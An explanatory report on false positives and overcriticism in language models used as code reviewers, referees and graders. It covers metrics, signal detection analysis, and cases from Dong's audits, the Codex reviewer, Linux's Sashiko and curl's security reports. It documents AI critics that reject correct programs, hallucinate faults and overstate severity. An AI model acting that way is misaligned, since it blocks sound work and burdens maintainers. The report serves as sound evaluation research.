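# False positives and overcriticism in language models used as critics and reviewers

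## What counts as a false positive from an AI critic, and how is it measured?

An AI critic is a language model used to find faults in a piece of work. Programmers run critics over code before merging it, researchers try them as referees on papers, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers, sometimes as part of training. A critic can miss a real fault, or it can report a fault that isn't there, which is called a false positive. Checking a false positive takes time, and an unchecked one can lead to sound work being rejected or needlessly changed.

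A grader is a critic that outputs only a score or a pass/fail verdict. Other critics write comments, which can be unhelpful without being false. A hallucinated fault is an untrue claim about the work, while a nitpick is true but too trivial to be worth the reader's attention. The difference looks like this in four common jobs.

| Job | Real fault | Hallucinated fault | Nitpick |
|---|---|---|---|
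| Reviewing a code change | An error check covers positive error codes and ignores negative ones | An off-by-one error at a loop boundary that is in fact right | A variable could have a clearer name |
| Refereeing a scientific report | The report gives a value of 1,000 where its own code yields 1 | A syntax error in code that has none | The columns of a data table could have fuller descriptions |
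| Grading an answer | The key says 1/2 and the answer is 0.2 | The key says 1/2 and the grader marks 0.5 as wrong | A right answer has more decimal places than it needs |
| Criticising another model's program | A function meant to keep users inside one folder tests only how the file path begins, so a folder with a similar name gets through | A crash on empty input, which the program already handles | A faster method exists, for a task where speed does not matter |

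Several of these examples are real cases. The unchecked error code appears in Kumar's *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark built from human code reviews. The folder test appears in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI. The refereeing examples come from Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), in which a model audited scientific results and data.

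A nitpick becomes a false positive when the critic wrongly treats it as a failure to meet the requirements. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted the reasons that five models gave for rejecting correct programs, and two of their categories are complaints about speed and readability. If a grader fails a program because a loop is slow, but the task set no speed limit, it has reported a breach of the requirements that did not happen, even though the complaint is true. A critic is overcritical if it tends to reject sound work or to list more faults than the work has.

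### Counting by item and by comment

The simplest case is a critic that gives one verdict per item, where an item might be a code change, a paper or an exam answer. A faulty item ends as a hit or a miss, and a sound item as a correct pass or a false positive. Three rates follow from the counts:

- Recall is the share of faulty items in which the critic reports a fault.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound items in which the critic reports a fault.
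- Precision is the share of the critic's reports that are right.

To measure the false positive rate, an evaluator needs clean items, meaning work known or assumed to be free of faults. If the test set contains only faulty work, the evaluator can measure recall but not how often the critic raises false alarms on sound work.

Critics that write comments are harder to score. Precision can still be measured as the share of comments that are right. The false positive rate can't, because its denominator would have to include every false comment the critic could have made but didn't, and nobody can count those. Some studies use the name for a different quantity. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) defines a reviewer's false positive rate as the fraction of its comments on clean papers that a panel judges clearly false. If a critic makes ten comments on each of 15 clean papers, and exactly one of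 the ten is false every time, its rate by that definition is 10%, but the share of papers that received a false comment is 100%.

Measured precision also depends on how results are averaged. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of AI code-review tools, computes precision separately for each pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base) and then averages the results, so that each pull request has equal weight. If a tool makes one comment on one pull request and it is correct, and nine on another of which one is correct, this average is 56%. Pooling the ten comments gives 20%. Both methods are valid, but a developer who reads all ten comments will find that only 20% are correct.

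Item-level scoring can miss false positives, because a critic can reject a faulty item for a false reason. Jin and Chen looked at buggy programs that models had correctly rejected and used GPT-4o to compare each explanation with the known bug. The explanation named the right type of bug in 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Item-level scoring counts all of these rejections as hits, but scoring each comment would probably reveal a good number of false positives.

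### The same error under opposite names

Papers on this subject use "false positive" in opposite senses. In medicine, a positive test means that the disease is present, and by analogy a critic's positive is a report of a fault. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) follow that convention in *Beyond Accuracy*, their work on AI overseers. Jin and Chen instead treat "the code is correct" as the positive verdict. The literature on training models with automatic checkers, of which Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*, also treats "correct" as the positive verdict, so a false positive there is a reward for a wrong answer.

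| What happens | If "faulty" is the positive | If "correct" is the positive |
|---|---|---|
| The critic rejects faulty work | True positive (hit) | True negative |
| The critic accepts faulty work | False negative (miss) | False positive |
| The critic rejects sound work | False positive | False negative |
| The critic accepts sound work | True negative | True positive |

This confusion can make an overcritical model look flawless. In one of Jin and Chen's settings, GPT-4o has a "false positive rate" of 0.00% and a "false negative rate" of 74.1% on a set of short Python problems, which means it caught every buggy program but rejected about three quarters of the correct ones.

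The meaning of recall also depends on what counts as a positive. Gupta and Joshi use it for the share of correct answers that a checker accepts. They report an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based checkers of mathematical answers, so these checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using the terms "false-accept rate" and "false-reject rate". Below, "false positive" always means a reported fault that does not exist, whatever term the cited study uses.

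### Why precision depends on how common faults are

If a critic with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate reviews 1,000 code changes, 200 of them faulty, it reports 160 of the faulty changes and 80 of the 800 sound ones. Its precision is 67%, because 160 of its 240 reports are right. If the same critic reviews 1,000 changes from a more careful team, only 20 of them faulty, it reports 16 of the faulty changes and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Its precision drops to 14%, so about six in seven reports are false, even though its recall and false positive rate are unchanged.

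In general, if a share p of the items is faulty, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

As p shrinks, the second term in the denominator dominates and precision falls. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in actual use unless faults are about equally common in both, which they usually aren't. Jin and Chen pair every correct program with a buggy one, so half their items are faulty, and on such a set the critic just described would have a precision of 89%.

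Dong's numbers allow the same calculation for a real critic. He had a model write solutions to short Python problems and discarded those that failed the visible tests, which left 110 defective programs and 910 correct ones. He ran his auditor on all 110 defective programs but only 150 of the correct ones. Over eight readings it flagged 30% of the defective programs and 16% of the correct ones, which gives 33 true reports and 24 false ones, a precision of 58%. At the same rates on all 910 correct programs, there would be about 146 false reports and precision would fall to 18%. Reporting recall and the false positive rate together avoids this dependence on the mix of correct and defective programs.

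### Sensitivity and criterion

A critic told to be stricter will usually catch more faults and raise more false alarms. The two rates alone don't make it obvious whether the critic has become better at telling faulty items from sound ones or just more likely to report a fault in any item. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people report faint signals, separates these two changes. It assumes that each item produces some level of suspicion in the critic, on average higher for faulty items than for sound ones, and that the critic reports a fault whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the spread around them. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

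Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. With H for recall and F for the false positive rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For the critic with 80% recall and 10% false positives, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. So d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2 = 0.22. A positive c means a threshold above the midpoint, and so a critic that leans towards silence.

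Now hold d′ at 2.12 and slide the threshold. The precision columns use the two teams from the base-rate example.

| Criterion c | Recall | False positive rate | Precision, 200 of 1,000 faulty | Precision, 20 of 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52% | 2% | 87% | 35% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 10% | 67% | 14% |
| −0.50 | 94% | 29% | 45% | 6% |

All three rows describe the same critic, with the same ability to tell faulty work from sound work. Each pair of recall and false positive rate is called an operating point. Someone who saw only the recall column would conclude that the bottom row described a much better critic than the top row.

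The shift is almost as hard to see in accuracy. On a test set that is half faulty, if the detection rate rises from 80% to 94% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 29%, accuracy falls only from 85% to about 82%, even though false positives nearly triple. Dong and colleagues found a real example in a related task, deciding when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. Low sensitivity calls for a more capable critic or better evidence, whereas a badly placed criterion may need only a different instruction or cut-off, as with the overseers studied by Chen and colleagues, whose accuracy fell while d′ stayed roughly level.

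The theory fits language models approximately. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the theory's central assumption, that pushing a model towards one answer moves its criterion without changing its sensitivity (d′). In the 14 comparisons where no condition sat at an extreme, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three, by 0.10 on average. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average, slightly more than the distance between the 80% and 94% rows above. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a false positive rate measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

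The formulas assume that suspicion varies equally among faulty and sound items. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tests this assumption with a version of the model that lets the two spreads differ. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers such as Chen and colleagues first apply a small correction to the counts. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion estimated from yes/no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. Two critics' values of c are therefore comparable only if both critics judged the same items.

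The evaluator's counting rule can also move the operating point. Dong's auditors graded each finding as a blocker or as advisory. When he counted only blockers, one model flagged about 4% of defective programs and 3% of correct ones. When he counted any finding, the same reviews flagged 59% of defective programs and 34% of correct ones.

### Who decides that a fault is real

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which faults are real. Evaluators have several ways to determine this, and each mislabels some reports.

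The easiest way to label code as correct is to run it against a test suite and see whether it passes. Dong acknowledges that a false positive then means only a flag on test-passing code. If the tests are thin, a critic that finds a real bug is marked as raising a false alarm. Gupta and Joshi cite a check in which the original tests for one benchmark accepted 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so larger suites can also mislabel code. Tests can also check for behaviour that the task description never mentions. Three families of auditor all failed to flag the same 57 defective programs, but two model raters judged that the description left the expected behaviour open in 44 of them, so it seems harsh to count those 44 as misses.

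Reference solutions and answer keys have a similar weakness, and some are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems. Even a correct key may be only one of several right answers. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most of these had been rejected over differences in language, formatting or notation. The problem is worse for open-ended review, because a reference patch covers only the faults it repairs. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) does not report precision because a comment that matches nothing in the reference may still be valid.

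Human reviewers' comments make a richer reference, but they also miss some real faults and contain some errors. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found 25 false positives among 1,987 substantive human comments, about 1.3%. To account for the missed faults, Kumar sorts AI comments into three groups: those that match a human comment, those that match none but are plausible, and those that are fabricated, such as a warning about a bug that doesn't exist. Only the fabricated comments are hallucinated faults. Sorting comments only into matched and unmatched would group the plausible ones with the fabricated ones.

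Evaluators can avoid some of this by planting the faults themselves. They then know what the critic should find, so they can measure recall fairly reliably, although people still have to decide whether a vague comment refers to the planted fault. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, annotators disagreed on 32 of 285 such decisions. Planting helps much less with measuring false positives, because the rest of the item may contain natural faults, so a critic's other comments could be right or wrong. Dong found real defects in some items he had built as clean. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in papers, states that it provides no evidence on false positives. Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert were more severe on average, and harder for people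 to catch, than the bugs reviewers had found in ordinary model output.

An alternative is to ask experts about each comment. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, pairs of scientists agreed in 87.6% of cases on whether an AI reviewer's point was correct, but in only 59.3% on how much it mattered. Some of the agreement on correctness is due to chance, because two people who both call most points correct will often agree anyway (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.47). Experts also disagreed about code review comments when three of them sorted 60 into bugs, valid suggestions and noise for *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), with pairwise agreement between 0.48 and 0.75. Counts of hallucinated faults are therefore considerably more reliable than counts of nitpicks, which depend heavily on who does the counting.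 McAleese and colleagues found that raters comparing critiques agreed more when they had a description of a known bug.

Zhang and colleagues follow more than 500,000 pull requests on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and count a tool's suggestion as right if the developer then acts on it, rather than relying on judges. Most of the authors work for the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for vendors of tools in it. The method is hard to game, because a vendor would have to change what thousands of developers do. But it counts a valid suggestion as wrong if the developer ignores it or fixes the fault in a later pull request. It can also count suggestions that aren't useful as right, if developers act on them because they are easy.

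Judging comments by whether developers acted on them seems mostly to overstate false positives. Experts read 150 of the tools' comments without knowing what the developers had done, and judged that 60.7% described real issues. For ten of the eleven tools in that sample, the share of comments the experts judged real was higher than the benchmark's precision. For Qodo it was lower, at 36% against 49%, but the experts read only 14 of its comments.

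Zhang and colleagues also scored tools against an expert list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests. The list was far from complete. In 41 cases, tools from at least three separate families raised the same concern and it was not on the list, so a scorer who trusts the list marks those comments as false positives. The tools' precision is on average about one and a half times their recall when judged by developers' actions, but about four fifths of their recall when judged by the expert list. The two methods agree more on how the tools rank by precision than on the precision values themselves. The rank correlation is 0.69, but with only 11 tools the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94.

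## How often do AI code reviewers report faults that are not there?

In controlled tests by Dong, AI critics flagged from 3% to 69% of correct programs, depending on the model, the task and what he counted as a flag. Reviewers in everyday use are harder to measure, because nobody knows which of the code changes they read are sound. Companies and maintainers mostly report how many comments somebody acted on or agreed with. Those figures roughly indicate precision but can't give a false positive rate.

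### Short programs with hidden tests

Dong preregistered his study of November 2026, fixing its hypotheses, intervals and stopping rules before the first model call. He tested the auditor in CrossAudit, a system in which one vendor's model checks the work of another's. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the short Python programs described earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra audited them. The typical problem had a 41-word description and a six-line reference solution. The auditor saw the description, some visible tests and the program, but not the hidden tests that decided whether the program was correct. All 110 defective programs had already passed the visible tests, which excluded the easy bugs, so recall on ordinary model-written code would probably be higher.

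On a single reading, the auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective programs and, as Dong's other figures imply, about 4.5% of the correct ones. Dong then took eight independent readings of each program and counted it as flagged if any reading contained a blocker. Recall rose to 30.0% (95% interval 20% to 41%), and the false positive rate rose to 16.0% (10% to 22%). The gains in recall shrank with more readings, but the eighth still added 1.9 points, so further readings would probably have caught more defective programs.

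Although recall nearly tripled, the auditor hardly got better at telling defective programs from correct ones. Its d′ was about 0.45 after one reading and 0.47 after eight, far below the 2.12 of the critic in the worked example above. Counting a program as flagged if it is flagged in any of several readings has much the same effect as lowering the threshold on one reading.

| Auditor | Readings | What counts as a flag | Recall | False positive rate | d′ |
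|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | Blockers | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | Blockers | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | Any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | Blockers | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | Any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | Blockers | 32.7% | 10.7% | 0.79 |
| Three models pooled | 20 | Blockers | 48.2% | 36.0% | 0.31 |

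The d′ values are calculated from Dong's rates, and each could be off by a few tenths because there were so few programs. GPT-6 Astra seems to balance the two rates best, but Dong found no comparison in which it clearly beat GPT-5.6 Terra on both.

The pooled row combines all the readings by GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that wrote the programs. Compared with eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra alone, pooling raises recall by 18 percentage points and the false positive rate by 20. Because Haiku wrote about eight correct programs for every defective one, the extra readings would catch about 20 more defective programs among all 1,020 but flag about 180 more correct ones.

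The auditor mentioned earlier, whose objections were mostly advisory, was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same vendor as the program writer. Its recall was 26.4 points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's when Dong counted only blockers, but 24.6 points higher when he counted any finding. With any finding counted, both models flagged defective programs about 1.7 to 1.8 times as often as correct ones, so neither has a clear advantage.

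The 26.4-point gap also partly reflects how Dong's system sampled the models. It ran Sonnet at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so eight readings found little more than a single reading did. GPT-5.6 Terra's readings varied more. The gap was only 10.1 points after a single reading. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a model is worse at auditing its own vendor's work.

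Dong checked whether some flags had looked false only because the tests missed real bugs. He had GPT-5.6 Terra read the 150 correct programs eight more times, and it flagged 20 of them. Another model extracted the specific inputs mentioned in each complaint, and Dong ran both the program and the reference solution on them. Two programs gave a different output from the reference on an input that the hidden tests don't cover, so those flags may point to real bugs. For nine programs, the outputs matched on every extracted input, which suggests that the flags were false. The other nine complaints included no usable input, so those flags could be true or false.

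### Defects that the task description never ruled out

As noted earlier, two model raters judged that the description left the expected behaviour open in 44 of the 57 defective programs that all three models missed. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list but doesn't mention empty lists. If the hidden tests expect zero and the program raises an error, the program counts as defective, but a critic that has read only the description has no good reason to reject it. If the critic complains about the gap anyway, the complaint counts as a hit for this program but as a false positive for one that happens to return zero.

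The figure of 44 is fairly uncertain. An earlier classification of the same 57 programs attributed 46 to edge cases that the visible tests didn't cover, and the result reversed when the raters first had to check whether the description determined the answer. Both raters were models, and one was the AI agent that designed and ran the study under Dong's direction. A third model, given a narrower question, classified 38 of the 57 as undetermined, but it gave the same answer on only 7 of 11 repeated items.

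Some outside evidence supports this. Other researchers had identified twelve problems in one of the benchmarks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of these appeared among Dong's defective programs, and his raters had already called nine of those undetermined.

For 32 of the 44 programs, Dong also had a model add one missing rule to the description, and an auditor then reread the same code. The auditor correctly diagnosed nine of the 32, up from none before. Adding filler text of the same length produced no correct diagnoses. But the nine successes came from only five problems, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.06), and in 23 of the 32 cases the added rule contradicted the hidden tests. The experiment is consistent with vague descriptions causing misses but doesn't establish that they do.

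When Dong tried to build a set of planted bugs, the auditor blocked 90 of the 92 programs with a planted bug after eight readings, and 11 of the 92 unmodified originals. Its recall was 98% on planted bugs, compared with 30% on natural ones, but its false positive rates were similar, at 12% on the planted set and 16% on the natural set. The two sets came from different problems, which may explain part of the gap in recall. Even so, a benchmark of planted bugs could make a reviewer look far more useful than it is on bugs that have already survived testing.

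### Clean items that were not clean

Dong ran three further studies on scientific work, which show that a raw count of flags can be very misleading. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra audited 74 supposedly clean reports, each presenting the output of a short scientific program, and flagged 12 of them (16%). Dong's team read the flags and found that eight were correct. For example, some reports misstated where an input came from, and others gave a unit that contradicted the code's documentation. The other four flags rested on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that wasn't there, so the false positive rate was about 5%.

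The second study used tables of physical measurements, 140 of them clean. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged four of the clean tables (2.9%), each time to ask for fuller descriptions of the columns, a nitpick that it graded as a blocker. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 (48%). In at least 48 of those 67, it made a claim that the file itself contradicts, such as a wrong number of rows or a missing column. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore hallucinated a fault in at least a third of the clean tables, while GPT-5.6 Terra hallucinated none. A single overall rate for AI reviewers would not show differences this large between models.

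In the third study, GPT-5.6 Terra audited scientific code without seeing any tests. Over eight readings, it flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. These results came after Dong reworded a task description that had led the model to flag 68.7% of the correct programs. An agent read a sample of 20 flags on correct code and found a mixture of real departures from the instructions, contradictions within the benchmark's own instructions, and tests too weak to tell good output from bad. The 36% therefore probably overstates the false positive rate, but nobody has established by how much.

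Dong also cites a test by Chelate and Heuer (2026) in which AI reviewers caught almost every planted flaw in statistical scripts but flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. These high rates may not apply to large software projects, since both tests used small, self-contained pieces of scientific code.

### Judges that accept wrong code

Some AI judges of code fail mainly by being too lenient. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to judge 2,686 Java and Python functions, some written by the same models and others by people. Each judge was given only the function and a description of its task, as a reviewer would be when no reference solution exists.

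The team first checked whether the tests used to determine the right answers were reliable. It dropped 86 of the 460 problems, 59 because the benchmark's own solution failed the tests and 27 because a function with an empty or dummy body passed. If those 27 had stayed in, judges would have been marked wrong for correctly rejecting functions that did nothing.

GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight judges, but it accepted half of the wrong functions. The smaller models did much worse, and some could not do the task at all. All eight models are old, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about current ones. It contrasts with the very harsh verdicts that Jin and Chen got in one of their settings from GPT-4o, a model of the same generation. The set-up evidently affected a good deal how harsh or lenient a model of that generation looked. In Dong's newer tests on short Python programs, misses were also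 more common than false alarms.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

The best-documented reviewer in everyday use is the one built into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe its training and deployment in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They argue that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they gave up some recall for higher precision, weighing the benefit of each comment against the effort of checking it. Their figures therefore describe a reviewer tuned to make few comments, and a team that asked the same model to list every possible problem would see many more false positives.

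Before deployment, people rated the comments that several versions of the reviewer made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the diff (the lines a change adds or removes), it made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could access the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model for code review improved it further.

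Access to the repository probably helps because a diff omits relevant code. A function that looks unsafe in the diff may be fine because the code that calls it always checks the input first, and a reviewer can only discover this by reading that code. Recall and precision both rose, which suggests that the extra context made the reviewer better at telling real faults from false ones, since a stricter threshold alone would have reduced recall.

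These ratings depend on people who often struggled to tell whether a comment was right. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found this hard when the code wasn't theirs. She had the same trouble with her own code. Several times she thought a comment was wrong and found out only after an hour of digging that Codex was right, so a rater with ten minutes per comment would have recorded a false positive.

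By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues report that it comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive, though developers who react may not be typical.

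Some of those pull requests had real faults, and OpenAI doesn't say how many, so the 36% is not a false positive rate. The 46% may also differ from precision, because a code change is an imperfect sign that the comment was right, as it was in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Developers may comply with a false comment when an agent can make the edit for them, since checking the comment could take longer, and they may dismiss a correct one, as Trębacz nearly did. If Codex resembles most of the tools in that benchmark, its precision is somewhat higher than the share of its comments that developers act on.

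The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may make more false comments on code that Codex wrote, which would be worrying because both use the same underlying model. But developers may also abandon an agent's pull request more readily than their own, in which case even a correct comment leads to no code change. Trębacz and colleagues treat the two figures as similar and conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on its own model's code. That seems plausible, but someone would need to check the comments themselves to confirm it.

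A separate experiment varied how much computation the reviewer could use. With a small budget, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious issues that authors had already confirmed, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on human-written code. However, the test set contained only known issues, so it couldn't show whether the reviewer's new findings were right.

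Vendors' comparisons of their own tools with rivals' are even weaker evidence, because the vendor chooses the code, decides which comments count as correct, and can leave out results it dislikes.

### What Linux kernel developers say

In March 2026 Roman Gushchin, a Google engineer, announced Sashiko, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review patches (proposed changes) sent to the Linux kernel's mailing lists. He reported that it found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. He said that false positives were much harder to measure. In his experience Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked or listed too many low-value issues.

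Stoakes (2026), a maintainer of the kernel's memory-management code, wrote in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that he had seen the AI reviewer Sashiko get "quite a bit wrong" and found it noisier than an earlier set of review prompts run through Claude. He also said it had found bugs in his own patches that he planned to fix. He wanted its false positive rate to come down before it started emailing its reviews.

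Gushchin had asked for a vetted set of perfect commits (accepted changes) on which to measure false positives. Stoakes doubted that the kernel contained any. Dong's experience with his clean reports suggests that this doubt is reasonable. The same doubt applies to any benchmark that includes "clean" pull requests, so someone has to read every flag on them before calling it false.

The news site LWN reported in *The role of LLMs in patch review* that Stoakes and others objected when Andrew Morton, the senior maintainer of the same code, proposed that patch authors should have to respond to Sashiko's comments. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Stoakes pointed out that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, and that a smaller share of individual comments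 did.

The hit rate per review can be much higher than the hit rate per comment. Suppose Sashiko writes 100 reviews with five comments each, and 60 of the reviews contain exactly one comment about a real bug while the other 40 contain none. The hit rate per review is 60%, but only 60 of the 500 comments, or 12%, are about real bugs. The other 88% need not all be false, since some would be nitpicks or reasonable questions.

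Sashiko's documentation puts its rate of false positives "well within 20% range", with most of them in a grey zone, based on limited manual review. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many comments the developers read or what they counted as false.

Paolo Bonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on the LWN article, wrote that most of the kernel developers he had talked to found Sashiko's false positive rate acceptable. He said it had found six things worth changing, including a few small bugs, in a recent series of his patches. He added that human reviewers raise false positives too, but these are just called questions.

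pm215 (2026), in a reply in the same thread, recalled an older standard. The makers of Coverity, a conventional program for finding bugs, had written that a false positive rate above 30% was definitely bad and that they aimed for less than 20%. They were counting the share of reports that were wrong, so their limit corresponds to a precision of at least 70%. Bonzini thought that a tool able to follow the wider logic of the code could afford more false reports than Coverity. He gave the example of a complaint about his own patch that was correct in principle but described a situation that can't currently arise. He thought it might still justify a comment in the code. For pm215 the cost was the same whatever the tool, because somebody has to work out that the report is wrong.

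These are the impressions of a few people, and developers who comment on such articles may hold stronger views than most. Still, critics and supporters describe much the same output. Both say it identified real bugs, and they disagree mainly about how many doubtful comments are acceptable for each real bug found.

### Security reports to curl

A small team assesses every report of a security flaw in curl, a tool with billions of installations that transfers data over the internet. In July 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop* (2025). The project ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, on 1 February 2026.

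A few months later, in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all involved AI, and 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. People choose which AI findings to submit, so this improvement may reflect more careful reporters as well as better models. It also followed the end of the cash rewards, which had given people a reason to submit unchecked reports.

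Two sets of scan results sent directly to curl show more clearly what the models themselves report. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a report made with Anthropic's Mythos model, which the project received in May 2026. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the results of a larger batch that the project received in November from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects.

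| Scan | Reported as vulnerabilities | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The false positive rate for the November batch depends on whether a real bug wrongly reported as a vulnerability counts as false. Of the 45 reports, 4 (9%) were wrong that the code had a fault, and 40 (89%), including those 4, were wrong that curl had a security vulnerability. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its bar for the lowest severity level, so it might have confirmed more of the reported vulnerabilities a year earlier.

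One of the four reports proposed a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove. If a developer had accepted that fix, any measure based on code changes would have counted the report as correct.

The three false positives in the Mythos report described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. So in both scans the models were much better at spotting defects than at judging how much they mattered. This fits the scientific peer review results described earlier, where experts agreed far more on whether a point was correct than on how important it was.

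Stenberg still says that the AI reviewers curl runs on its own pull requests regularly catch problems, and that its code would be worse without them. AI tools other than OSS-Scanner had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in under a year. An Anthropic researcher using OSS-Scanner also found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. But Stenberg writes that the maintainers are overloaded, and that the project may reconsider taking part if the scanner keeps sending such trivial findings.

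The Linux kernel's security team has had similar trouble. According to new documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), most of the bugs people report to the team are regular bugs wrongly labelled as security bugs. Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complained in May 2026 that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He was mainly complaining about duplicates, because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. A duplicate report can be accurate and still waste a maintainer's time, so measures of precision or false positives would not reveal this problem.

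Both projects have since changed their rules. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more people can help assess them. Rudra (2026) reported in December, in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, that the kernel now also sends bugs found with AI through its public process. Keeping a bug secret mostly delays the fix when several people are likely to find it within days.

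## Does asking a model to find problems make it invent them?

Asking a model to find problems often makes it invent them, though the effect depends heavily on the wording and the model. Small changes to the instructions have more than doubled the share of correct programs that a critic rejects in some cases, and cut it by almost half in others. Just telling a model that errors exist seems to have little effect. In most of the experiments, the model lowered its threshold for reporting faults, so it reported more of them in both sound and faulty work, with little sign that it became worse at telling the two apart.

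### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen ran the most direct test. They took more than 700 short Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of small programming problems, and QuixBugs, a benchmark of algorithms with known defects. Each task came with one correct program and one buggy one. Five models read the task description and one of the programs, without any tests, and had to say whether the program met the requirement.

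The experiment used three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation that referred to particular lines and for a corrected program. The table gives the share of HumanEval's correct programs that each model rejected. Jin and Chen report two sets of results for the third prompt, and the last column shows the second set, which is the baseline for a filter they built.

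| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | With explanation and fix, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

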